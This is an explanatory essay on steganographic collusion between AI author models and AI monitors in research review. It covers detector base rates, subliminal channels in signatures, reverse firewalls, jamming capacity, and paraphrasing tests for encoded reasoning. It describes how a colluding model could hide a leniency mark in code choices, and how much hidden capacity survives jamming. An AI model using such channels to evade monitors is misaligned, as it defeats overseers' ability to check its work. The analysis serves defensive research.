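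The odd wording in the private reasoning of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, may have a related origin. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" where they made little sense as English. Researchers still disagree about why. The words could be shorthand that helps the model reason, or a by-product of training that rewarded correct answers regardless of how the reasoning read.

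Work on other models gives some support to each view. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that accuracy fell by about half when models had to answer from only the readable parts of their reasoning, which suggests the unreadable parts were useful. But when the same model attempted a question repeatedly, its more readable attempts were no more or less likely to be right. Neither result suggests a message to another system, but neither could rule one out.

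Anthropic has seen something similar in its own models. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes the company's account of reviewing several hundred thousand training transcripts, which Claude models summarised. In a few training environments, the reasoning of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 filled up with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long runs. The models usually returned to normal language before addressing a person. Belshaw also regards this as closer to compression than to a private language.

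The switch back to normal language matters for research review because a finished manuscript is written for people. Its prose should be much plainer than the messages between agents that Emergence measured, or the o3 examples, which come from reasoning that the model did not write for a reader. A monitor that reads only the manuscript therefore faces a lower background rate of strange language than one that also reads the author's notes. But if the developer withholds the notes, the monitor loses the most likely place to find an honest explanation of an odd result.

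### Code is more regular than English, except where it matters

Hidden signals look easier for a defender to spot in code than in English, because code is more predictable. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr, Su and colleagues (2012) trained simple statistical models to predict the next word of English text or the next token of a program, where a token is a word, number or punctuation mark. The better the prediction, the fewer bits it takes to record what came next. English needed around eight bits per word, while Java, a common programming language, needed less than half as many per token.

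Much of this regularity comes from punctuation. In *Natural Software Revisited*, Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) found that separators such as brackets and semicolons made up 44 per cent of the tokens in their Java collection. When they removed separators and the language's fixed keywords, the code was still repetitive, but less so than earlier work had suggested. Programmers have almost no freedom over the removed tokens. They make most of their free choices in the remaining ones, which are mostly names, numbers and calls to other code.

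Hindle and colleagues also found that a model trained on one project predicted code from other projects less well. Each project has its own coding patterns, which a detector has to learn from that project's code. A new research project has too little code for this, so a detector trained elsewhere will rate its honest code as surprising.

Published research code is also often broken. In *A Large-Scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution*, Trisovic, Lau, Pasquier and Crosas (2022) ran more than 9,000 files written in R, a language for statistics, from over 2,000 datasets that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse archive. They ran each file in a clean environment, and 74 per cent stopped with an error. In *A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta, Braganholo and Freire (2019) tested notebooks, which are documents that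 combine code with its results. About 24 per cent of those they tried to run finished without an error, and only about 4 per cent reproduced their saved results. The notebooks came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and many were not research.

A code file can fail for mundane reasons, such as a missing library or a path to a folder on the author's laptop. Abandoned settings, unused variables and unexplained numbers are also normal in code that someone wrote to answer one question and never expected to run again. These innocent oddities make a hidden signal harder to spot.

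Broken code also makes signal jamming riskier. If the original program never ran, the developer has no output to check the rewritten version against.

People wrote nearly all of the code in these studies. AI-written research code may fail less often and look tidier, because an AI author can run its program before submitting it and follow a style guide consistently. That would make accidental oddities rarer, but it would have much less effect on unfamiliar thresholds and analyses, which are odd because the research is new.

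### One artifact in 10,000

The background rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. In the following example, all the rates are invented. Suppose one artifact in 10,000 carries a collusion signal and a detector flags 90 per cent of those. If $\pi$ is the share of artifacts with a signal, $s$ the share of those that the detector flags and $f$ the share of honest artifacts that it flags by mistake, the chance that a flagged artifact really carries a signal is

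$$P(\text{signal}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Among a million artifacts, 100 carry a signal and the detector flags 90 of them. Everything then depends on $f$.

| Honest work flagged by mistake | False flags per million artifacts | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (routine code) | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 1 in 557 |
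| 20% (research code) | about 200,000 | 1 in 2,223 |

A developer has time to investigate every flag in routine code, but a laboratory that produced 10,000 research code artifacts a year would get about 2,000 flags and could expect one artifact to contain a signal. At two hours a flag, checking them all would take 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two people, and they might examine the signal without recognising it.

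The odds against any given artifact start at 9,999 to 1, and making them even takes about 13.3 bits of evidence. A flag from the detector supplies $\log_2(0.9/0.001)\approx 9.8$ bits on routine code, but only $\log_2(0.9/0.2)\approx 2.2$ bits on research code.

A second detector with the same error rates would help if the two made their errors independently. Both would then flag the same piece of honest research code 4 per cent of the time, and about 1 in 495 double flags would be real. But their errors probably would not be independent, because an unfamiliar method that caused an error in one would tend to cause an error in the other.

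The example also spreads signals evenly over all artifacts, which is unrealistic. Most author models might never send one, while a colluding model might mark a noticeable share of its work. A developer could therefore look at a model's overall flag rate rather than individual flags. Suppose a colluding model marks 1 per cent of its output. On routine code, its flag rate rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, so 1,000 programs would produce about ten flags, compared with one for an honest model. On research code, the rate rises only from 20 to 20.7 per cent. The developer would need about 13,000 artifacts to separate those rates by two standard errors, and would also need to know the honest rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. That precision seems unlikely given the variation Emergence reported between repeated runs.

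None of the studies above measures the 20 per cent figure. Emergence's judges assessed whether a reader could understand a message, not whether a detector would suspect it. A better detector might ignore most jargon and flag far less. But for its flags on research code to be as informative as those on routine code in the example, it would need to cut false flags 200-fold while still catching 90 per cent of the signals.

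### What stricter style rules would buy

If research code is noisy because it is written untidily, a simple fix would be to require fixed conventions and templates. These would reduce the number of innocent oddities and leave less room for a hidden signal.

This is good advice for mechanical matters. A formatter can rewrite spacing and layout after the author has finished, so the author loses nothing and the monitor never sees those choices. The R study gives a rough idea of how much mechanical repair can achieve. When Trisovic and colleagues used software to fix common problems such as file paths and missing libraries, the failure rate dropped from 74 to 56 per cent. That is worthwhile, but it removed only about a quarter of the failures. Failing to run is different from looking suspicious, but if rules of this kind cut false flags by the same proportion, from 20 to 15 per cent, about 1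 flag in 1,700 would be real.

Larger reductions require rules about content, which can interfere with the research. For example, a rule could allow only the leading digits 1, 2 and 5. The author would then have to replace the earlier example's step size of 0.00037 with 0.0002, which is 46 per cent too small, or 0.0005, which is 35 per cent too large. For many experiments that would make no difference, but if the discovery is that a method works only within a narrow range of step sizes, the rule would hide it.

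The rule would also leave enough room for a hidden mark. A number with two significant digits has 90 possible values at a given scale, or about 6.5 bits if all are equally likely. Under the rule it has three possible values, or about 1.6 bits. Seven such numbers, freely chosen, can still hold about 11 bits, which is enough for the ten-bit mark described earlier, and most experiments have more than seven settings.

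The usual way to soften such a rule is to let the author use any value but require an explanation for each unusual one. In exploratory work, these explanations add up quickly. If each took ten minutes, a researcher who tried 40 unlisted settings in a week would spend almost seven hours writing them. An AI author would write them in seconds, but somebody would still have to read them, and each one would add a paragraph of free choices that could hide a signal.

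A developer could avoid most of this downside by applying the rules only when the author submits a result for approval. The author, or preferably a trusted model, would rewrite the final method in a standard form, and the monitor would see only that version. Someone would still have to show that the standard version does what the exploratory one did, which is hard if the effect depends on a detail no one understands yet.

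Style rules that ask models to be brief could also backfire. Developers often use them because text costs money and reviewers have little time, but in *GlossoGen*, a limit on communication was one of the conditions under which agents stopped writing English.

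## Removing hidden channels from digital signatures

Style rules only reduce an author's free choices, but cryptographers can remove every free choice from the process of creating a digital signature. A digital signature is a long number that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures look random, and nobody can reword them, because changing a single digit almost always makes the check fail.

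Researchers have known for more than forty years that a digital signature can also carry a hidden message. They have since found several ways to prevent this, some with proofs.

### Counting missiles without finding them

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the problem to 1978, when the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's security engineering textbook, giant trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, and observers could not tell a loaded truck from an empty one. The purpose was to force the Soviets to hit all 1,000 silos to destroy the missiles in a first strike.

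The Soviets would want proof that the field held no more than 100 missiles. Each silo would contain a sealed Soviet sensor that detected whether a missile was present, signed its yes-or-no result, and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Without the signature, the Americans could have replaced a "yes" with a "no". The Americans insisted on reading every report to make sure it contained only that one bit.

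According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the arms company TRW developed the system with the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Experts had already approved it when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons, who worked there, realised that the signatures themselves could carry information. Identifying one silo in 1,000 takes only ten bits, the same size as the collusion mark worked out earlier. The first hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, but at two bits per report, five reports would have been enough to identify a silo.

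Simmons illustrated the flaw in 1985 with a simplified case in which two different coded messages decode to the same correct report. The host, the country whose territory the sensor monitors, decodes whichever message arrives and finds nothing hidden in its contents, but a receiver who knows about both versions also learns one bit from which one the sensor sent. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

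The Soviets would have built the sensor and also read its reports, so the Americans, like the warden in the prisoners' problem, could read everything that passed through their station and still miss a message hidden in it.

ScienceBlogs reports that the NSA thought Simmons's method would work in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never built the system, which Simmons attributes mainly to its cost. A later missile treaty relied on sampling instead. The Soviets could name 20 silos, for example, and the Americans would uncap them for Soviet satellites to inspect. This didn't require a Soviet signing device in the silos, so there was no signature in which to hide a message.

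One ScienceBlogs reader doubted that the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the newer MX. If so, the plan concerned a different missile, but the weakness in the signatures would be the same.

Negotiators faced a similar problem with a ban on nuclear tests, which each country would monitor with seismic sensors on the other's territory. Whichever side built the sensors, the other would suspect hidden functions. Under some proposals, one side would build several devices and the other would take a sample of them apart. AI developers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings, so they have no equally good way to inspect an author model and have to deal with its outputs.

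### Where a signature leaves room

Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature. Different random numbers produce different valid signatures, so one message can have an enormous number of valid signatures. The signer is free to choose among them.

In the two schemes Simmons analysed in 1985, a signed message was three times as long as the message alone. One third carried the message and another third protected against forgery. The remaining third did nothing useful, and a dishonest signer could fill it with hidden information.

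Newer schemes also leave plenty of room for hidden data. In *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures*, Hartl (2018) calculates that a standard signature from EdDSA, a fast and widely used scheme, can hide about 252 bits, almost half its length. Sensors in a power grid may send 50 measurements a second. A sensor that signed each one with EdDSA could leak 12,600 bits a second, and every signature would still pass verification.

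Reducing the randomness in each signature does not necessarily remove the hidden channel. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015) showed in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* that, for a broad class of schemes, tampered software can leak the secret key over many signatures without the user noticing, even if each signature contains only one random bit.

### Leaving only one valid signature

The simplest remedy is to replace the random number the signer chooses with one computed from the message and the secret key by a fixed rule. Signing the same message twice then gives the same signature. EdDSA already works this way, so at first sight it should have no room for a hidden message.

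However, nobody else can check whether the signer followed the rule because, as Hartl points out, the calculation involves the secret key. A signature made with a different number also passes verification. The warden therefore has to trust the signer, even though the warden is there because the signer may not be trustworthy.

Some schemes remove hidden channels by allowing exactly one valid signature for each message. A warden who has the public key can run the ordinary check on one of these unique signatures and know that the signer had no other valid signature to choose. Ateniese and colleagues proved that unique signatures resist tampering if, for every possible message, the tampered software's signature almost always passes the check. This proof doesn't cover software that produces an invalid signature only on a rare trigger message. For that case, they proved a weaker guarantee, against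 attackers who see signatures only on random messages. A warden who checks every signature would stop an invalid one, but somebody might still learn something from the missing signature.

The same distinction applies to the rules a developer gives an AI author. "List the functions in alphabetical order" is like a unique signature, because anyone can check whether the author followed it. "Choose the clearest name for each variable" is more like the EdDSA rule, because an author that picked a name for another reason could claim it seemed clearest.

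Preuß Mattsson, Thormarker and Ruohomaa (2024) report, however, that determinism can expose signing devices to attackers who measure their physical behaviour or deliberately cause errors in their calculations. Their *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures*, an informational draft for the Crypto Forum, a research group on internet cryptography, proposes putting some randomness back. This gives a dishonest signer little it did not already have, since nobody could check its random numbers anyway. But an auditor can no longer test a device by having it sign the same message twice and comparing the results.

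### Letting the warden add randomness

A signer can keep its random numbers if it does not control them alone. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the warden help to choose them. The method uses a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which hides a number but prevents the sender from changing it later. For each message, the procedure is roughly as follows:

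1. The signer picks a random number and sends the warden a commitment to it, together with the message.
2. The warden picks another random number and sends it to the signer.
3. The signer multiplies the two numbers, uses the product to make the signature, and opens the commitment.
4. The warden checks the commitment and the signature. If both are correct, the warden makes a last random change to the signs of some of the numbers and forwards the result.

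The signer must commit to its number before it sees the warden's. Otherwise, it could choose its number to get whatever product it wanted. With this order, the product is random even if the signer's number was a coded message. The warden can verify all of this without the secret key. Desmedt suggests that the host country could play the warden's role in treaty verification. The other side would only have to trust the host not to help set up a hidden channel, since the host still could not forge a signature.

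The signer can still send one bit by deliberately failing a check, which makes the warden halt the procedure. Desmedt does not count this as subliminal, because the warden sees it happen and can punish the signer. But one bit is enough for an author to ask a monitor for leniency. A failure would also be less incriminating in research than in missile counting, since honest research code often fails to run. The developer's best response is probably to show the monitor only the version that passed, without revealing how many attempts came before.

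Desmedt lists other gaps. A signer can hide information in its choice of public key, but not much, because the key stays the same from one message to the next. It can also hide information in physical features of the transmission, such as small variations in timing.

The method also requires the warden to take part in every signature. Hartl considers two alternatives for EdDSA that avoid some of this. In the first, the signer publishes a list of values derived from its random numbers before it knows what it will want to hide. It could still hide something while drawing up the list, and it can sign only as many messages as the list has entries. In the second, the signer attaches a mathematical proof that it followed the rule, but the proofs are very large and take a lot of computing.

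### Changing the signature on its way

A warden can also leave the signer alone and change the signature afterwards. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz developed the general form of this idea in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), after Edward Snowden's disclosures about tampered hardware and weakened encryption standards. A reverse firewall sits between a possibly compromised computer and the outside world, and changes the messages passing through so that the computer can't leak anything.

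A good reverse firewall has three properties. It does not break the communication if no one has tampered with the computer. It preserves the communication's intended security even if someone has. And it prevents the computer from leaking information.

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz define the last property through a game. An adversary writes a tampered version of the computer's software. A coin toss then determines whether the firewall relays messages from the tampered version or an honest one, and the adversary tries to guess which from the firewall's output. The firewall has the property if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Applied to research review, this would mean that even a monitor that had helped design the mark could not tell a marked artifact from an unmarked one after jamming.

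The firewall holds no secret keys, and the communication must be secure without it when the computer follows the protocol. A user can chain several firewalls from different suppliers and needs only one to work correctly. This suits a developer who has few trustworthy helpers.

Ateniese and colleagues built such a firewall for signatures. It works for schemes with a public method for turning a valid signature into one chosen at random from all valid signatures for the same message. If the firewall receives a valid signature, it sends on a random replacement, which erases the signer's choice of signature. If the signature is invalid, the firewall returns an error and shuts down permanently.

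Ateniese and colleagues prove that a firewall must shut down after one error to keep signatures both usable and safe from forgery. Otherwise, the signer could gradually leak its secret key through a series of valid and invalid signatures. A research laboratory could hardly stop work every time an AI author submitted broken code, so it would have to tolerate some failures. Each failure that the monitor could observe would give the author another chance to signal.

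The definition does not cover the timing of messages. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz say that any real firewall has to handle timing, for instance by always waiting the same time before forwarding a reply. A developer could do something similar by sending artifacts to the monitor in daily batches, in random order.

*Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen, explains that research on these firewalls typically also assumes that a tampered device still does its job. The assumption is reasonable for signatures, where anyone can see a failure. An author that sabotages research does its job badly, possibly without anyone noticing, so a developer who borrowed these proofs would need a separate quality check to tell whether an artifact is as good as it should be.

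The theory has had limited effect on practice. Desmedt declared the problem solved in 1988, but Ateniese and colleagues found in 2015 that the schemes in use for web certificates and secure connections were all vulnerable, although fast and well-established alternatives existed. Hartl, Annessi and Zseby (2018) concluded that no existing countermeasure gave sufficient protection to network protocols secured by EdDSA. The problem persists largely because people chose these schemes for speed and convenience, and the remedies either require a different scheme or slow the existing one down. A developer still designing a format for AI research submissions could avoid some of that trouble by specifying the arbitrary parts from the start.

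### Jamming only some of the choices

Re-randomisation replaces all of the signer's choices, but signal jamming on a research artifact will usually miss some of the choices made in producing it, and a surprising amount of information can survive in those.

Suppose an artifact contains two-way choices that honest authors settle either way equally often. The developer replaces each one, with probability $r$, by the result of a coin toss. Half of the replacements match the author's choice by luck, so the option that the monitor sees differs from the author's with probability $r/2$. Information theory then gives the most that each choice can reliably carry, which is its capacity:

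$$C = 1 - H\!\left(\frac{r}{2}\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$. When the developer replaces half of the choices, the error rate is 0.25 and $H(0.25)$ is about 0.81, which leaves about 0.19 bits per choice.

| Choices replaced | Error rate | Capacity per choice (bits) | Capacity of 1,000 choices (bits) |
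|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.714 | 714 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.189 | 189 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.046 | 46 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.007 | 7 |
| All | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing half of the choices therefore removes about four fifths of the capacity, but the roughly 190 bits that remain are still 19 times what a ten-bit mark needs. When $r$, the share of choices replaced, is close to 1, the capacity per choice is approximately $0.72(1-r)^2$ bits. Halving the share of choices that the developer misses, for example by raising coverage from 96 to 98 per cent, therefore cuts the capacity to about a quarter.

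Larger artifacts need more thorough jamming, though. The developer has to replace about 88 per cent of 1,000 choices to bring them below ten bits, and about 96 per cent of 10,000 choices.

These capacities are upper limits. To get near them, the author and the monitor would need to share a highly redundant code, and an improvised signal would do much worse. If the mark consisted of ten choices and the monitor accepted it only when all ten were intact, it would survive 50 per cent jamming with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6 per cent. A test in which light jamming destroys nearly all the signals may therefore show only that the colluding models had not prepared for jamming.

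The formula also assumes that the developer misses choices at random. Suppose a jamming tool handles 95 per cent of the choices perfectly but always misses the same 5 per cent. In an artifact with 1,000 choices, an author who knows which 50 the tool misses can hide a full bit in each, or 50 bits in total. If the missed choices varied unpredictably, the capacity would be less than 2 bits. A program that tidies code but never changes the comments misses the same choices every time. Adding another tool that handles comments would probably help more than running the first one twice.

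### Which parts of research have agreed equivalents

The remedies for signatures work because everyone agrees on which signatures are equivalent. Anyone can check whether a signature is valid with a public equation, and the receiver has no honest reason to prefer one valid signature to another. The warden can therefore replace one with another without understanding the message or asking permission. A few parts of a research artifact come close to meeting these conditions.

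Formatting is the clearest case. A formatter works out the logical structure of the code, discards the author's layout and writes the structure out in a standard way. Each structure has only one permitted layout, so the result is like a unique signature. The developer can check the formatter by comparing the structure before and after. Ordinary software can do all of this, so the developer doesn't have to trust another AI model. Even a tampered-with formatter would have difficulty helping the author if it ran after a sound one, because the author's layout would already be gone.

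Different orders of independent steps are also agreed to be equivalent, so the choice of order can carry hidden information. Ten such steps can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, enough to encode about 22 bits. Sorting the steps alphabetically removes all of this capacity.

Confirming that the steps are independent is difficult. Two steps that look unrelated may take numbers from the same random number generator, so swapping them changes both results. Even addition can depend on order, because computers round as they go. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. The difference rarely matters, but the developer must decide how large a difference to accept instead of requiring identical outputs.

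Random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator, are harder to clear of hidden messages. After the author submits the code, the developer can draw a new seed and run the program again. This is simpler than Desmedt's method because the developer can choose the seed without the author's involvement. It also stops an author from trying many seeds and reporting only the most flattering result.

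A new seed changes the numbers in the results. If a paper claims that a method improves accuracy on average over many runs, a fresh set of runs should support the claim about as well as the original did. If the improvement disappears, the developer has learned that the result was fragile, whether or not anyone had hidden a signal in the seed. The main obstacle is the time and computing required, since few laboratories would repeat a training run of several weeks just to replace the seed.

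Rounding can sometimes remove hidden information from a numerical result because slightly different values can be statistically equivalent. If an experiment measures an accuracy of 0.7342 with a standard error of 0.01, the last two digits mean almost nothing but could carry about 6.6 bits of hidden information. The developer can report 0.73 without losing anything of interest. This works only when the author's error estimate is right, and someone may need the original digits later to reproduce a calculation.

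For most of the other choices in a research output, nobody knows which alternatives would work equally well. There is no equation for checking whether a step size of 0.0004 would work as well as 0.00037, or whether another threshold, test case or method of analysis would have supported the same conclusion. A developer can find out by experiment in a particular case, but jamming the channel then requires doing more research.

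Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also describe a limit that better knowledge would not remove. In a commitment scheme, the sender eventually opens the commitment and reveals a message of its own choosing. They point out that no reverse firewall can allow this and also stop the sender from leaking information to the receiver, because the scheme exists to deliver the sender's message. A research paper has the same purpose. The author chooses which question to pursue and which finding to report, and the monitor can't review the paper without seeing those choices.

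## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning

A developer who wants to remove arbitrary wording from prose has to rely on a paraphraser's judgement, because prose has no equivalent of the public check on a signature. People already paraphrase AI-written text to remove watermarks, the statistical marks that some systems leave. The best-known use of paraphrasing against hidden content is a test that Anthropic runs on its own models.

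The test concerns a model's scratchpad, or chain of thought. A model that earns rewards for correct answers might learn to store information in arbitrary features of its scratchpad, such as the style of a list, and use that information a few lines later. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. The same model writes the hidden message and reads it.

### How the test works

Fabien Roger described the first version in 2025, in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* It has four steps:

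1. Collect 10,000 correct maths scratchpads from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each one.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it learned to reason this way. Train one to imitate the original scratchpads and the other to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies 1,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and compare their accuracy.

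Each copy writes its own scratchpad in the style it learned. If the original reasoning depended on hidden content that the paraphraser removed, the second copy could not have learned that content and should do worse.

If the paraphraser always replaced one arbitrary option with the same alternative, the hidden content would survive in a new form, and the second copy could learn that instead. Anthropic therefore told the paraphraser to follow standard rules and sampled its output with some randomness. The instructions also asked for common formatting, because the base model might struggle to imitate an unusual style. Anthropic dropped about one in ten scratchpads because their length changed by 25 per cent or more.

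A simpler method would be to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it and let the model continue from the paraphrase. Anthropic found in an exploratory trial that this distracts the model. Asking it to divide its thoughts into blocks reduced accuracy by 7 per cent, even without paraphrasing.

Two more copies served as controls. One learned to answer with an empty scratchpad and the other to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the content of the written reasoning helped, not only the extra time to compute.

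### A gap of about 1.4 points

The two main copies had very similar accuracy. In the discussion below the forum version of *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger estimates how much encoded reasoning could still be there. He assumes that the paraphraser broke at least 20 per cent of the link between arbitrary features of the text and the reasoning that followed. If performance falls in proportion, the contribution of encoded reasoning is at most five times the gap between the copies. He puts that limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4:

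$$\frac{1.4}{0.20} = 7\text{ points}.$$

The scratchpad as a whole improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so encoded reasoning would account for at most about a seventh of the benefit. Roger says a gap of about 5 points on a new model would worry him a lot. By the same arithmetic, encoded reasoning could then contribute 25 points, or about half the benefit.

The limit is uncertain because each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1 point. If the two errors were independent, the true gap could be as large as 4.2 points, which would raise the limit to 21. Those figures are probably too high, because both copies answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise.

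The assumption of proportional loss matters more. A code that repeated each piece of information several times could lose a fifth of its carriers and still work, leaving no gap to multiply. But nobody was paraphrasing Claude's reasoning during its training, so nothing obviously rewarded that kind of repetition. Roger calls his argument a rough sketch and cautions that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the benefit.

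His other experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Paraphrasing each scratchpad in separate chunks gave slightly worse results. Weaker base models had much lower accuracy overall, but again it made little difference which scratchpads they had learned from. Deleting 5 per cent of the words at random hurt performance slightly and deleting 20 per cent hurt it much more, whether the scratchpads were originals or paraphrases. Roger considers this result ambiguous, because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text of any kind.

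Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (*System Card*, 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026). *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, an outside commentary, reports that training on paraphrased scratchpads did not harm Opus 4.6's performance. *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of the April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that training on original and on paraphrased scratchpads again gave nearly identical results on maths, with about 86.4 per cent of answers correct.

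The table of contents of the September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no such test, but it does list a test of how well the model can control what it writes in its scratchpad. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at this and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model can have this ability without ever using a code, but the ability makes earlier reassuring results a poorer guide to newer models.

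### Why either result is ambiguous

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic is the only leading AI company to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. They argue that Anthropic's method can't settle whether a model is encoding its reasoning, because each possible result has both innocent and worrying explanations.

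| Result | Intended reading | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The copies do equally well | The reasoning did not depend on hidden content | The paraphrases still contained it, or neither copy learned to use it |
| The copy trained on paraphrases does worse | The paraphraser removed useful hidden content | The paraphraser lost real reasoning steps, or its text was harder to learn from |

Anwar and colleagues tested the first of these explanations by training models to hide a fact in summaries of loan applications. They found that some hidden signals survived even aggressive paraphrasing.

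The possibility that neither copy learns the code is harder to test. Ten thousand examples may be too few for a base model to pick up what another model developed over a long course of training, and both copies would then do equally well without it. A partial check would be to compare the copy trained on the originals with the model that wrote them. If the copy did as well as that model, it would be hard to argue that it had missed something important. If it did worse, it could be missing a code or just ordinary skill.

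Anthropic's published examples show how a paraphraser can damage honest reasoning. In one, Claude correctly works out that the cosecant of 330 degrees is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks its answer. The paraphrase replaces this mild hesitation with "This is wrong." It also gives the sine of 30 degrees as "about" one half, when it is exactly one half. The copy trained on such paraphrases seems to have learned to reject correct work, since on the same problem it finds the correct coordinates and immediately declares them wrong.

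Accuracy hardly suffered, presumably because the copy could ignore a false "This is wrong" and still reach the right answer. So the test tolerates a fair amount of damage to the content. A small loss of meaning is therefore less likely to be mistaken for encoded reasoning, but good accuracy doesn't show that the paraphrases were faithful.

Roger had raised several of these objections himself. His post warns that a paraphrase may change too little, or may change the text in a reversible way, and that an unfamiliar style could lower performance even if the original text hid no code. He tried to limit these problems with the standard rules, random sampling and common formatting. He also accepts that paraphrasing would not remove a code in the text's meaning, though he guesses that such codes are as rare in current models as any other kind.

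Anwar and colleagues qualify their criticism too. They planted their signals through explicit training, and codes that arise naturally may be messier and easier to destroy. Loan summaries also leave more room for choice than maths does. They conclude only that paraphrasing can fail. The combined evidence makes it unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied heavily on a fragile code to solve maths problems, but it is much less informative about sturdier codes or other subjects. Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the steganographic gap as a more direct check, and they have trained a paraphraser to reduce it.

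### What carries over to research writing

A reassuring result in Anthropic's test would provide almost no evidence about collusion signals, because the test can only find hidden content that helps a model solve problems. A ten-bit mark used to ask a monitor for leniency wouldn't help with that, so removing it would leave accuracy unchanged.

The test also tolerates mistakes better than research review does. Anthropic could discard a tenth of its scratchpads, and a bad paraphrase among the other 9,000 or so made little difference to the average. A laboratory reviewing a manuscript needs a faithful version of that particular manuscript, and if the result is new, the laboratory has no answer key like the one for MATH.

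Anwar and colleagues measured how often paraphrasing damages content. They had an AI model paraphrase the loan summaries under two sets of instructions, a mild one adapted from Roger's and an aggressive one that told it to disrupt every possible hiding place while keeping the meaning. The mild version preserved the content of 97 per cent of the summaries and the aggressive one 84 per cent. The same model judged whether the content was preserved, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

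The paraphrases contained errors that would ruin a methods section. "$11,457" became "more than $11,000". Annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742, which is wrong by a factor of 12. Twelve years became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent". Some paraphrases added claims that were not in the original.

Even the mild version's error rate adds up in a long document. If each of a paper's 50 paragraphs ran the same risk as one loan summary, the chance of at least one damaged paragraph would be

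$$1-0.97^{50}\approx 78\text{ per cent},$$

and with the aggressive version it would be above 99.9 per cent.

The developer keeps the original, so these errors need not reach the published paper, but they do affect what the monitor sees. If the paraphraser introduces a mistake and the monitor flags it, a person can check the original sentence and dismiss the objection in a minute. But when the paraphraser removes a mistake the author made, the monitor has nothing to flag, so nobody checks the original.

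Anwar and colleagues have some evidence of this second problem. They trained a model to accept or reject loan applications based on ordinary summaries with no hidden content, then gave it aggressive paraphrases. The share of applications it rejected when it should have fell from 67 to 59 per cent. Its accuracy on applications it should have accepted rose from 71 to 74 per cent, an increase small enough to be chance. The vaguer wording had removed bad news, such as high expenses. Heavy paraphrasing, though meant to prevent leniency, could make a research monitor more lenient in the same way.

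### A methods paragraph, sorted

Here is a short methods paragraph in which everything, including the citation, is invented:

> We trained 24 networks with a step size of 0.00037. We froze the embedding layer for the first 1,200 steps in half of them, following Okafor and Lind (2025). We compared the groups by settled loss, $S = L + 0.3\sigma$, where $L$ is the mean validation loss over the last 500 steps and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Two runs diverged, so we left them out. Among the rest, freezing the layer reduced settled loss significantly ($p = 0.03$).

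Validation loss measures a network's errors on data it did not train on. Freezing a layer means holding its values fixed while the rest of the network trains. A training run diverges when its errors grow out of control.

| Part of the paragraph | Examples | What a paraphraser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | "We compared the groups by", "so we left them out" | Reword it |
| Technical terms | "froze", "settled loss", "diverged", "significantly" | Change them only with expert care |
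| Numbers, equation and citation | 0.00037, $S = L + 0.3\sigma$, Okafor and Lind (2025) | Leave them alone |

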